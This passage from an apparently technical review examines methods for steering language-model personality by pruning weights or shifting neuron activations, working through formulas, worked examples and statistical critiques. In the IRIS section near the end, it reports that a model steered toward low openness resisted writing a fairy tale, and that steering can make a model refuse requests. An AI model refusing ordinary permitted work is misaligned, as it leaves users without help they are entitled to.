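where $\mu_j^{+}$ and $\mu_j^{-}$ are channel $j$'s average activations for the two personas, $v_j^{+}$ and $v_j^{-}$ are the variances of those activations, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fraction is a standardised difference. With two equally large sets of text, it is the effect size known as Cohen's d divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Dividing by the spread favours channels that differ consistently. A gap of 0.5 between the averages counts for more in a channel whose activations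 hardly vary than in one that swings by several units from token to token.

A drawback of standardising is that the score no longer measures how much a deletion would change the output. A channel with tiny activations can score highly if its small difference is consistent. It is unclear whether $\mu$ averages signed or absolute activations. If a channel averages −2 on introverted text and 0 on extraverted text, a signed average would assign it to the extravert even though it is more active on the introverted text.

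The function $\phi$ turns the standardised difference into a score that can't be negative. Ye and colleagues give ReLU and softplus as examples. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version that never reaches zero. The choice can change the mask, as the table shows for the same four inputs. The table assumes that both variances are 0.08 for every input, so the denominator is 0.4, and that the extravert scores use the difference with its sign reversed.

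| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mask keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert mean minus extravert mean | −0.9 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | |
| Standardised difference | −2.25 | 4.25 | 0 | 2.00 | |
| Introvert score, ReLU | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.20 | 2 and 4 |
| Introvert score, softplus | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 2 and 3 |
| Extravert score, ReLU | 2.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and a tie |
| Extravert score, softplus | 2.12 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 1 and 3 |

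With ReLU, the introvert mask no longer includes the shared input. The extravert mask has only one input with a positive score, so it needs another rule to select its second. With softplus, the contrastive scores produce the same two masks as plain Wanda. Ye and colleagues don't say which function they used.

Their contrastive version of Sparse divides each score by a total before comparing the personas:

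$$C_{ij}=\big|\tilde S_{ij}^{+}-\tilde S_{ij}^{-}\big|,\qquad \tilde S_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}}{\sum_k S_{ik}}$$

Without the division, a persona whose texts produce larger activations overall would be assigned most of the weights. The text describes this step as column-wise too, but the formula sums the scores along each row. The formula must be the correct version, at least if the scores have the form $|w_{ij}|$ times activity. Dividing by a column total would cancel the activity and give both personas the same values, so every difference would be zero.

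Applying the formula to the plain scores in the example gives the introvert shares of 0.10, 0.45, 0.34 and 0.11, and the extravert shares of 0.70, 0.05, 0.23 and 0.02. Inputs 1 and 2 separate the personas most, with differences of 0.60 and 0.40. Normalising removes one bias but can introduce another. Input 3 scored 0.30 for both personas, but its share is larger for the introvert, only because the introvert's total score is smaller.

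Ye and colleagues tested contrastive pruning on Anthropic's model-written questions. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the plain mask to the left of each arrow and the contrastive mask to the right.

| Model and method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, Wanda | 51.5 → 54.0 | 54.5 → 66.0 | 89.0 → 95.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, Sparse | 52.0 → 56.5 | 58.5 → 64.5 | 84.5 → 96.0 |
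| LLaMA-3-8B, Wanda | 57.0 → 58.5 | 64.0 → 69.5 | 86.0 → 94.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Sparse | 59.5 → 60.5 | 65.5 → 66.0 | 87.5 → 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Wanda | 54.5 → 57.5 | 60.0 → 66.0 | |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Sparse | 55.5 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 67.5 | |

Accuracy rises in all sixteen comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same questions and probably the same calibration texts, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck. The individual gains are less certain. All the scores are multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with tests of 200 questions. If so, the smallest gain is one more correct answer.

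On LLaMA-3-8B, Ye and colleagues also contrasted wealth-seeking with power-seeking, a related persona rather than an opposite one. The contrastive masks again beat the plain ones on the wealth test, by 3 points for Wanda and 5.5 for Sparse. However, plain Wanda scored 56 here, compared with 64 when the other persona was wealth-rejecting. A plain mask uses no text from the other persona, so its score should not have changed. They don't explain the 8-point gap, which is a reason for caution because it is larger than most of the gains from contrastive pruning.

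### Why two masks must sometimes overlap

After scoring the weights, Ye and colleagues assign them to two disjoint masks, which share no weights. In the main text, each weight goes to the persona for which it scores higher. A problem with this rule is that the masks can differ in size. In the worked example, the normalised scores put inputs 2, 3 and 4 in the introvert's mask and only input 1 in the extravert's, instead of half of the row in each. The method in the appendix gives the "seek" persona its top $K$ inputs, then selects the "reject" persona's inputs from what remains. Each mask can then have the right size, but its contents depend on which persona goes first. With the plain scores, if the introvert goes first, it gets inputs 2 and 3, and the extravert gets 1 and 4. If the extravert goes first, it gets 1 and 3, and the introvert gets 2 and 4.

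Neither rule can produce two disjoint masks of the full size when the sparsity is below 50 percent. Each mask needs $K$ of the $n$ places in a row, and with no sharing the two together need $2K$ places, so

$$2K\le n\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-\rho\le\tfrac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho\ge\tfrac12$$

Rounding aside, two masks at 40 percent sparsity must overlap. In a row of ten inputs, each mask should keep six, so at least two inputs must be in both. If the second persona can't reuse any of the first's inputs, it gets only the remaining four, and its real sparsity is 60 percent. At exactly 50 percent, it has to take every leftover input regardless of score, which is why the extravert in the example ends up with input 4, whose score is only 0.02. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that two masks at 40 percent sparsity will overlap, but they don't explain how this fits with excluding the first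 persona's weights.

Above 50 percent sparsity, the masks can be disjoint, but the persona whose mask is chosen second may work less well. Some weights matter for nearly any text, including those that read the unusually large channels. Earlier research cited by Sun and colleagues found that setting those channels to zero badly damages a model's predictions. The first mask will include many of these weights, so the second can't use them. Ye and colleagues don't report separate scores for the rejecting masks, so their results wouldn't reveal such damage.

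The MBTI masks can't have come from contrastive pruning, which produces disjoint masks. At 60 percent sparsity, two disjoint masks would each keep a different 40 percent of the weights and so disagree at 80 percent of positions, but the reported introvert and extravert masks disagree at 1.34 percent. The personality-type results therefore appear to come from the plain masks, and the evidence for contrastive pruning from behaviours such as wealth-seeking.

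### Choosing the sparsity

A mask that removes very few weights will barely change the model's answers, and one that removes too many will ruin them. To find a good level, Ye and colleagues built MBTI masks at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent sparsity and measured how often the model took on the intended type. With Wanda, the rate peaked at 68.75 percent at 40 percent sparsity, then fell to 43.75 percent at 60 percent sparsity. With Sparse, the rate rose to 75 percent at 60 percent sparsity and declined slightly at 80 percent sparsity.

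The published success rates don't come with counts, but they match 11 of sixteen types for Wanda at 40 percent sparsity, 7 at 60 percent, and 12 for Sparse. If this inference is right, the two methods' best results differ by one type, or 6.25 percentage points. With sixteen trials and a success rate near 70 percent, the standard error is about 11 points, so even Wanda's four-type drop could partly be chance. Unmasked LLaMA-3-8B also already answers as an ENFJ, so an ENFJ mask on that model could count as a success without changing anything.

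Ye and colleagues conclude that Wanda works best at moderate sparsity, while Sparse needs more pruning to isolate a persona. Their results are consistent with this, but they come from one random seed and from the same test the researchers used to pick the best setting.

The result at 80 percent sparsity is surprising given other pruning research. When Sun and colleagues removed 70 percent of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 84.50, so the model could barely predict ordinary text. Adjusting the remaining weights lowered perplexity only to 29.65. Removing 80 percent would normally do even more damage, yet the Sparse masks kept most of their success. One possible reason is that larger models tolerate pruning better. Another is that a questionnaire requires only a choice between fixed options, which a badly damaged model can still make, so a success rate on such a test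 doesn't show that the model can hold a conversation.

There is also direct evidence that pruning can destroy a persona. Kim and colleagues tested four general-purpose methods that remove whole neurons or larger parts of the model. At 25 percent sparsity, all four cut a 3-billion-parameter Llama's role-play score from 83 to below 50 out of 100. The researchers didn't test Wanda or SparseGPT, which remove individual weights and usually do less harm. Still, a persona mask has to shift the model's answers while preserving enough of the model to express the new personality.

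### Pruning some layers less than others

Ye and colleagues found that the intuition and sensing masks differed less from each other than the introvert and extravert masks did, and the same was true of the judging and perceiving masks. Types that differ in one of these weakly separated dimensions were easily confused, so a model with the INFJ mask could answer as an INFP. The researchers suggested pruning more heavily for these dimensions and making the masks more selective in the later MLP blocks.

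Their experiment instead compares a uniform sparsity of 60 percent with a setting labelled "MLP 0.3", which presumably means that they removed only 30 percent of the MLP weights but still 60 percent of the attention weights. The difference between the intuition and sensing masks grew from 0.75 to 0.91 percent, and between the judging and perceiving masks from 0.76 to 0.89 percent. The success rate rose from 43.75 to 56.25 percent, or from seven types to nine if the count is again out of sixteen.

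Ye and colleagues take this as support for choosing the sparsity layer by layer, but a simpler explanation is that they removed fewer weights. In LLaMA-2-13B, the MLP matrices hold about two-thirds of the weights that the masks cover, so the new setting has an overall sparsity of about 40 percent. Wanda's success rate was 68.75 percent at a uniform 40 percent sparsity, compared with 56.25 percent for the layer-aware mask. This comparison assumes that both experiments used the same model and method, which the matching figure of 43.75 percent at 60 percent sparsity suggests. If so, sparing the MLP was worse than pruning everything evenly to the same total. An experiment would have to keep the total number of removed weights fixed to show that their distribution matters.

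### Mixing two masks

A user might want a model that is fairly introverted and slightly more analytical than usual. Ye and colleagues tried to build one by combining 70 percent of an introversion mask with 30 percent of a thinking mask, taking the weights with the largest magnitudes from each. (Their description names introversion twice, but the results table makes the intention clear.) The MBTI questionnaire gave these scores for the two sides of each dimension:

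| | Introversion / extraversion | Sensing / intuition | Thinking / feeling | Perceiving / judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked model | 5 / 9 | 5 / 15 | 8 / 12 | 9 / 10 |
| Mixed mask | 8 / 6 | 7 / 13 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 |

Introversion rose by three points and thinking by two, as intended. Sensing also rose by two, although nothing in the mixture was meant to affect it. Ye and colleagues describe the result as "fine-grained and continuous persona control", but one mixture is limited evidence for that claim. They don't give scores for the introversion mask alone or for other proportions, so we can't tell from the table whether 70 percent of a mask has less effect than all of it.

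The recipe may also mix the two masks very little. Suppose each mask keeps 40 percent of the model's weights, and the two are nearly as alike as the introvert and extravert masks. The largest 30 percent of the weights in the thinking mask will mostly be among the largest 70 percent in the introversion mask. Adding them would bring in few new weights, so the combined mask would keep about 28 percent of the model's weights instead of 40. It would be close to a sparser introversion mask, and some of the change in the scores could come from the extra pruning. To test for graded control, researchers could vary the proportions in steps, keep the total number of weights constant, and check whether the two target scores change with the proportions while the other scores stay the same.

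## Selecting neurons and changing their activity

Neuron methods change activations instead of masking weights, so they need a rule for choosing which neurons to change. Deng and colleagues' NPTI chooses neurons by how often they fire, while Zheng and colleagues' DPN-LE chooses them by how far their average activation shifts. To steer LLaMA-3-8B on one trait, NPTI changes about 43,000 neurons and DPN-LE about 1,400.

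### Choosing neurons by how often they fire

NPTI starts from the model's answers to the PersonalityBench questions, one set for each end of a trait. In each set, the share of tokens on which neuron $i$ is active, meaning that its gate output is above zero, is

$$P_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x_t)_i>0\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of generated tokens and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The selection depends on the difference between the two ends of the trait:

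$$\delta_i=P_i^{+}-P_i^{-}$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 900 of 2,000 tokens (45 percent) in the extraverted answers and on 500 of 2,000 (25 percent) in the introverted ones. Then $\delta$ is 0.20, which is above the cut-off of 0.10, so NPTI treats the neuron as supporting extraversion. If $\delta$ were below −0.10, NPTI would treat it as supporting introversion. One of the neurons that Deng and colleagues found for agreeableness, number 12,975 in layer 15, has a value above zero on most tokens when the model plays an agreeable person and below zero on most when it plays a disagreeable one.

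Counting prevents a few extreme activations from dominating the result, but it ignores how strong the activations are. A neuron whose activation rises from 0.5 in introverted answers to 3 in extraverted ones is active on every token in both, so its $\delta$ is zero and NPTI doesn't select it. A neuron whose activation stays near zero can have a large $\delta$ even though its activation hardly changes.

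### Pushing the neurons in NPTI

To make the model more extraverted, NPTI replaces each neuron's original activation $n$ with

$$n'=\begin{cases}\min(0,\,n) & \text{if the neuron supports introversion}\\ n+\gamma\,a_{95}\,f(\delta) & \text{if it supports extraversion}\\ n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To make the model more introverted, it swaps the first two cases. The intervention strength $\gamma$ is 1.4 for LLaMA-3-8B. The value $a_{95}$ is the neuron's own 95th percentile, which its activation normally exceeds on only one token in twenty. It scales the push to each neuron's usual range. The function

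$$f(\delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}$$

gives a bigger push to neurons that differ more between the two ends. Here are the additions for a neuron whose 95th percentile is 2.

| $\delta$ | $f(\delta)$ | Addition at $\gamma=1.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.82 | 2.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 2.72 |

The additions are large. When $\delta$ is above about 0.24, the addition alone exceeds the 95th percentile, so a neuron that used to fire strongly on an occasional word now does so on every token. The clamp on opposing neurons makes a much smaller change, because it can only remove a neuron's existing positive activation.

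NPTI changes a neuron's gate output before the model multiplies it by the matching output of $W_{\text{up}}$. The $W_{\text{up}}$ output depends on the text, so adding the same amount to the gate can raise the neuron's final output at one token and lower it at another. For example, adding 2.29 raises the final output by 1.15 if the $W_{\text{up}}$ value is 0.5, but lowers it by 0.46 if the value is −0.2.

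### Choosing neurons by effect size and magnitude

DPN-LE records each neuron after that multiplication, at the last token of 1,000 high-trait and 1,000 low-trait prompts. It computes two numbers from the records. The first is the plain difference between the averages,

$$s_i=\bar h_i^{+}-\bar h_i^{-}$$

and the second is the effect size, Cohen's d, which divides that difference by the pooled standard deviation:

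$$d_i=\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{i,+}^2+\sigma_{i,-}^2)/2}}$$

To be selected, a neuron must have a $d$ above 0.8 or below −0.8, and the size of its $s$ must be in the top 0.5 percent. Zheng and colleagues apply both tests in layers 12 to 31 of LLaMA-3-8B, counting from 0. The table shows four invented neurons, with 0.5 as the assumed minimum size of $s$ for passing the second test.

| | High-trait average | Low-trait average | Standard deviation | $s$ | $d$ | Result |
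|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.33 | Selected |
| Neuron B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.50 | Fails on magnitude |
| Neuron C | 3.00 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Fails on effect size |
| Neuron D | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | Fails both |

Neuron B best separates high-trait prompts from low-trait ones, but changing its activity by the usual difference between them would barely affect the model. Neuron C's average activity differs as much as neuron A's, but its values on the two kinds of prompt overlap heavily.

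During generation, DPN-LE adds $\gamma s_i$ to every selected neuron to raise the trait and subtracts it to lower the trait. Because $s_i$ is signed, adding it raises neurons that are more active on high-trait prompts and lowers those more active on low-trait prompts. A strength of $\gamma = 1$ moves a neuron by the gap between its two averages. Neuron A would go from its low-trait average of 0.40 to its high-trait average of 1.20. If its activation without any persona were 0.80, halfway between the two, the same change would take it to 1.60, well above its high-trait average. The gap is also measured just before the answer starts, so it may be the wrong size for a token in the middle of a sentence.

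A weighted version, DPN-LE$_w$, multiplies each push by a number between 0.75 and 1, giving the higher weights to neurons with larger effect sizes.

### Which test does the selecting

According to counts by Zheng and colleagues, NPTI selects an average of 21,223 neurons for the high end of a trait and 22,140 for the low end, while DPN-LE selects 711 and 713. Because each method changes both groups at once, NPTI alters about 9.5 percent of all the neurons in the model, and DPN-LE alters about 0.3 percent, or 0.5 percent of those in the twenty layers it uses. NPTI's sets range from 10,278 neurons, for high conscientiousness, to 31,790, for low openness, while DPN-LE's range from 661 to 746.

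Those numbers are probably steady because the magnitude test determines the selection, and it always passes the same share of neurons, 72 in each layer. The effect-size test alone would pass 5,799 neurons (40.5 percent) in layer 12 for openness, and 4,363 even with a cut-off of 1.0.

The effect-size test removes few of the neurons that pass the magnitude test. At 72 neurons a layer, about 1,440 neurons pass the magnitude test across twenty layers. Zheng and colleagues report final sets ranging from 1,407 neurons (agreeableness) to 1,433 (extraversion), so the effect-size test removed at most about 2 percent. They report a similar figure, 1 to 4 percent, for the layers and traits they checked. In practice, DPN-LE picks the neurons with the largest average differences and then discards a few inconsistent ones.

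Requiring neurons to pass both tests greatly reduces the number selected. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) uses the same two statistics to find neurons that respond to harmful requests, with a cut-off of 1.0 for $d$, but it accepts a neuron that passes either test. That rule would select thousands of neurons for openness in layer 12 instead of about 70.

The effect-size cut-off also differs between models. Zheng and colleagues lowered it to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B because, they say, activation differences are weaker in that model. Their counts don't fit this explanation well. In the first layer they steered in each model, an average of 39.8 percent of Qwen's neurons pass the 0.8 cut-off, compared with 28.9 percent of LLaMA's. The reason for the lower cut-off may lie in Qwen's later layers, for which they don't give the same breakdown.

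### Effect size, significance and testing many neurons at once

Zheng and colleagues describe their effect-size test as a test of "statistical significance", but the two are different. Significance measures how surprising the difference would be if the neuron responded to both kinds of prompt in the same way, and unlike effect size, it depends heavily on the number of examples. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the standard error of $d$ for groups of $n_1$ and $n_0$ examples:

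$$\text{SE}_d=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0}{n_1n_0}+\frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_0)}}$$

A cut-off on effect size is more useful here than a cut-off on significance. With 1,000 prompts on each side, a neuron with a $d$ of only 0.1 is significant at the 5 percent level, because 0.1 is more than two standard errors from zero. But that neuron barely separates individual prompts. If its activations follow a bell curve, a random high-trait prompt produces a higher activation than a random low-trait prompt only 53 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent at a $d$ of 0.8.

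The formula also gives a 95 percent interval of 0.71 to 0.89 for a $d$ of 0.8. The interval should probably be wider, since the 1,000 prompts on each side reuse only 80 personality descriptions. Counting each description only once would widen it to 0.48 to 1.12, and a new set of descriptions could then move many neurons near the cut-off to the other side of it.

Another problem with significance is that testing many neurons at once can produce many false positives. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that if no real effects exist, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the significance level. For 60 tests at the 5 percent level, the expected number is 3. DPN-LE searches twenty layers containing 286,720 neurons. If none had a real effect, testing each at the 5 percent level would produce an expected 14,336 false positives,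 ten times the number of neurons the method selects.

The standard correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the average share of false positives among the selected results. *Time to adjust* (2020) explains that this share matters because two false discoveries are tolerable among fifty results but not among four. DPN-LE doesn't use such a correction and doesn't really need one. For a neuron with no real difference, a $d$ of 0.8 would be 18 standard errors from zero. Even if only the 80 descriptions counted as independent samples, it would be 5 standard errors from zero, and we would expect fewer than one of the 286,720 neurons to reach it by chance. With only 20 prompts on each side, thousands would.

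A neuron with a $d$ of 0.5 fails the effect-size test because its two distributions overlap too much, but its $d$ is 11 standard errors from zero, so the difference is almost certainly real. This also casts doubt on Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that neurons that pass the magnitude test but fail the effect-size test may differ by chance.

A difference can be real without having anything to do with personality. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained language model with random weights, where some components of the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests removes that example, but it doesn't remove effects that are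 far larger than chance and still no larger than those in a random network.

The selected personality neurons could be responding to differences in wording. Descriptions of extraverts and introverts contain different words, and those words change the activations of any network, even an untrained one. Running the DPN-LE selection on a copy of LLaMA-3-8B with random weights would show how many neurons pass the 0.8 cut-off when the model has learned nothing about personality. If the share were near 40 percent, the effect-size test would provide little information about the trained model.

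*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses the same statistic more cautiously. Sparse autoencoders re-express a model's activations as a large set of separate features. The paper ranks these features by how well they distinguish reasoning from other text, and the top 100 have an average $d$ between 0.675 and 1.043, depending on the model, layer and data. It treats them only as candidates and tries to falsify the idea that they are related to reasoning. In the personality contrast, thousands of neurons in a single layer have effect sizes of that order, which makes it even more important to test what they do.

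### How strength and thresholds affect the answers

Zheng and colleagues varied the intervention strength while keeping the selected neurons fixed. An LLM judge rated the answers for the trait and for fluency. Each trait score adds two ratings from 1 to 5, the rating for answers steered up and the reversed rating for answers steered down, so the maximum is 10. An unsteered model scores about 6 because it gives the same answers both times. Fluency is also a sum of two ratings, with a minimum of 2. The table shows averages over the five traits.

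| Strength | DPN-LE trait | DPN-LE fluency | DPN-LE$_w$ trait | DPN-LE$_w$ fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.32 | 9.98 | 7.12 | 10.00 |
| 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 | 7.84 | 9.89 |
| 1.0 | 8.59 | 9.33 | 8.33 | 9.63 |
| 1.2 | 8.85 | 8.17 | 8.68 | 8.84 |
| 1.5 | 8.49 | 5.42 | 8.66 | 6.58 |

At a strength of 0.8, the trait score has moved about halfway from 6 to 10, and the text is still fluent. At 1.0, the trait is clearer, but the text starts to lose fluency. Beyond 1.2, the trait score also falls, presumably because the judge detects little personality in broken text.

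Traits differ too much for a single strength to suit them all, which the averages don't show. At a strength of 1.5, the trait score for agreeableness reaches 9.51 and fluency is still 8.74, but for extraversion the trait score falls back to 6.20 and fluency drops to 2.67, close to the minimum. The main trait score reported for DPN-LE, 9.11, appears to use the best strength for each trait and direction, from 0.8 to 1.5. However, Zheng and colleagues measured the method's side effects on reasoning at 0.8, where the trait score is only 8.02.

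They also conclude that weighting makes the method more robust. But the weights are between 0.75 and 1, so they reduce the total push. If the weights are evenly spread, the weighted version at a strength of 1.0 is about as strong as the plain version at 0.875. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives the plain version a trait score of 8.23 and a fluency of 9.66 at that strength, almost the same as the weighted version's 8.33 and 9.63. At a nominal strength of 1.5, the weighted version does slightly worse than the plain one at the equivalent strength. Lowering the plain version's strength seems to work just as well as weighting.

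The number of neurons has a similar effect. With the strength fixed at 1.0, selecting the top 0.1 percent of neurons gave a trait score of 7.55, and selecting the top 0.5 percent gave 8.59. Selecting 3 percent raised the score only to 8.68, while fluency fell from 9.33 to 7.78. Zheng and colleagues take this as confirmation that a small set of specific neurons works better than a larger, less specific one, but the test doesn't quite show that, because adding neurons at a fixed strength also increases the total change in activity. Three percent of neurons at a lower strength might match 0.5 percent at a strength of 1.0.

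Deng and colleagues found the same trade-off in NPTI. A higher strength or a lower cut-off for $\delta$ made the trait clearer and the text less fluent. They chose the 10-point cut-off because fluency levelled off there while the trait score was still fairly high. When they removed the function $f$, so that every supporting neuron received the full change in activity, trait scores stayed about the same but fluency fell for most traits. The neurons with a small $\delta$ apparently contribute little to the personality and cause much of the loss in fluency.

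They also tried steering only one layer, or five neighbouring layers, for agreeableness and neuroticism. Steering the middle layers had the most effect, although the later layers contain more of the selected neurons. Steering all the layers worked better than steering any small group of them, so NPTI steers the whole model.

*Psychological Concept Neurons* also found that changing neurons in one layer isn't enough to control the model's answer. LLaMA-3-8B had to name the Big Five trait that a questionnaire statement describes. To select neurons for extraversion, the researchers ranked the statements by each neuron's activation and checked whether those about extraversion came first. They then set the top 30 percent of neurons to extreme values from their normal range, the 99th percentile for the target trait and the 1st for the trait they wanted to suppress. When they did this in layer 16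 alone, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state switched to the target trait more than 80 percent of the time for some traits, but the model's answer almost never switched. Steering neurons throughout the model changed the answer to the target up to about half of the time, and attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "neuroticism" often produced "extraversion" instead. The task was to recognise traits, not to express them, but the results show that neurons can carry clear information about a trait and still give weak control over what the model writes.

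### Weighing the benefit of a push against its cost

NPTI and DPN-LE both choose neurons for their link to the trait, without checking what else those neurons do. A neuron that responds to sociable language might also help with arithmetic. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, include that cost in the calculation. They multiply every MLP neuron in the model by its own coefficient:

$$\alpha_j=1+c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j+\lambda}$$

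Here $g_j$ estimates how much scaling neuron $j$ would promote the wanted behaviour, and $F_j$ estimates how much it would disturb the model's output on general text. The constant $c$ sets how much change is allowed overall, and $\lambda$ prevents division by very small numbers. If two neurons promote the behaviour equally but one disturbs output on general text four times as much, it gets roughly a quarter of the other's adjustment. Wu and colleagues also cap the coefficients to avoid extreme values.

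On Qwen3-4B, this cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 15.50 to 1.75 percent, while the average score on general tests fell by 1.11 points. Wu and colleagues tested safety, toxicity and hallucination, so we don't know how well the approach would work for personality. It also needs gradients to estimate $g_j$ and $F_j$, so it isn't training-free in the strict sense. A version for personality that needs less computation could record which neurons are active on arithmetic problems and exclude them from the selection. Zheng and colleagues suggest something like this as future work.

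### Combining traits

NPTI has a separate set of neurons for each end of each trait, so a user can change the activity of two sets at once. Deng and colleagues tried this with six pairs of traits and compared the model's answers with those it gave when a prompt named the two traits.

In one test, the model had to decide whether to cancel a family trip for a new adventure. It chose the adventure when the activity of its neurons for openness and low conscientiousness was raised, but kept to the family trip when the prompt was used instead. This is a good result for NPTI, because dropping a commitment for something new expresses both traits.

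Other examples are less convincing. For an extraverted and neurotic person, the researchers write that the prompt brought out the extraversion and ignored the neuroticism. But the prompted answer includes hyperventilating and an attempt to calm down, which sounds neurotic. For a closed and disagreeable person, NPTI produced someone who prefers tradition but avoids heated debates, which is hardly disagreeable. The prompt produced someone who was rude but dismissed tradition as outdated rules, so the closedness was missing.

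These are single, unscored answers, so they show that combinations are possible but not how often they work. Overlap between the sets could cause problems because NPTI's formula raises a neuron that supports extraversion and clamps one that supports calmness, but doesn't cover a neuron that does both. With 27,427 neurons for high extraversion and 16,313 for low neuroticism, about 1,000 would appear in both sets by chance alone. Zheng and colleagues haven't tested combinations with DPN-LE.

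### Adjusting the neurons to the situation

NPTI uses the same extraversion neurons whether someone asks about a party or a job interview. Wei and colleagues built IRIS (Identify-Retrieve-Steer) to take the topic into account. They sorted the PersonalityBench questions into 30 topics, and IRIS stores a separate set of neurons for each. It changes the neurons' activity with the same formula as NPTI.

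When a new question arrives, IRIS compares the model's activations under a high-trait and a low-trait prompt. It then measures how similar that difference is to the stored pattern for each topic. A softmax function turns the 30 similarities into weights $e_t$ that are positive and add up to 1. Each supporting neuron receives

$$n'=n+\sum_{t\,:\,\text{neuron in set }t} e_t\,\gamma\,a_{95}\,f(\delta_t)$$

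If there were only three topics, with weights of 0.5 for relationships, 0.3 for work and 0.2 for travel, and the full push were 2, a neuron in all three sets would get the full push. A neuron only in the relationships set would get 1, and one only in the travel set would get 0.4. General extraversion neurons therefore always get the full push, while the push on specialised ones depends on the weight of their topics. IRIS also clamps the opposing neurons of any topic whose weight is above 0.10.

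Wei and colleagues compared IRIS with NPTI on the PersonalityBench test questions and on SPBench, a new set of 450 questions spread evenly over the 30 topics. The table shows trait scores for LLaMA-3-8B.

| | PersonalityBench, NPTI | PersonalityBench, IRIS | SPBench, NPTI | SPBench, IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.36 | 8.82 | 9.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.09 | 8.51 | 8.66 |
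| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.90 | 9.58 | 9.63 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 9.94 | 9.53 | 9.59 |
| Openness | 8.50 | 9.63 | 9.04 | 9.33 |
| Average | 9.43 | 9.59 | 9.09 | 9.26 |

On PersonalityBench, the whole improvement comes from openness. The average of the other four traits falls slightly, from 9.67 to 9.57. On SPBench, every trait improves a little, but the questions come from the same 30 topics as the stored neuron sets, which favors IRIS. Five human judges who ranked answers from four methods also preferred IRIS, giving it an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.62 for NPTI. IRIS also had the higher average on the newer Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, by 0.06 and 0.31 points.

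It is less clear that matching the topic causes the improvement. Wei and colleagues trained a separate classifier to label each question's topic, then measured how often that topic was among the two that IRIS weighted most. On PersonalityBench, the rate ranged from 6.1 percent for agreeableness to 20.6 percent for openness, while guessing would give 6.7 percent. The accuracy for agreeableness is no better than chance, although they call the accuracy high. Compared with NPTI, agreeableness lost the most and openness gained the most. This may be related to how accurately IRIS matched the topics, but five traits are too few to establish a pattern.

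The softmax step is also doubtful, because cosine similarities can't exceed 1 and a softmax over 30 numbers that close together gives nearly equal weights. If one topic has a similarity of 0.5 and the others 0.3, the best match gets a weight of 0.040 and each of the others gets 0.033. To reach the 0.10 needed for clamping, a topic's similarity would have to be 1.17 above all the others, which is hardly possible for related patterns of activity. Either the researchers sharpened the similarities in a way the formula leaves out, or IRIS clamps almost no opposing neurons.

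With nearly equal weights, IRIS would mostly favour neurons that appear in many topic sets. That could be useful, because a neuron that distinguishes extraverts from introverts on 25 topics is less likely to be responding just to parties, for example, than one that does so on a single topic. Comparing IRIS with a version that weights all topics equally would show whether the improvement comes from adapting to the situation or from favouring consistent neurons.

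The extra comparison for each question raises the average time per answer from 0.09 to 0.15 seconds. A closer match to the trait can also make the model less useful. When the researchers asked for an imaginative fairy tale from a model steered towards low openness, NPTI's version complained but still wrote an imaginative story. The IRIS version resisted the task, as a conventional person might. Wei and colleagues consider the IRIS response more faithful, but they acknowledge that such steering can make a model refuse a user's request.

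## Measuring whether the personality changed

A researcher who has amplified a model's extraversion neurons can use several kinds of test to check whether the model has become more extraverted. A model can pass one kind of test and fail another.

| Test | Example for extraversion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The model rates "I like to go to parties" from 1 to 5 | A habit of agreeing with everything |
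| Multiple-choice item | The model picks the more outgoing of two replies | Whether it would write that reply itself |
| Open-ended answer, LLM judge | The model describes what it would do at a party, and a second model rates the answer | Biases of the judge, such as a preference for long answers |
| Human ranking | People order the answers from several methods | How large the differences are |
| Internal reading | A formula estimates the trait from activations | Whether the trait reaches the text |

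Ye and colleagues rely heavily on multiple-choice tests, and say that one of them measures "recognition accuracy". A model can recognise a greedy answer without tending to write one. Guessing between two options also scores 50 percent on average, so the 51.5 percent that one of their masks scored for power-seeking is hardly any evidence that the mask had an effect. Deng and colleagues built PersonalityBench around open-ended questions partly because they considered multiple-choice tests prone to bias.

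### Agreeing with everything

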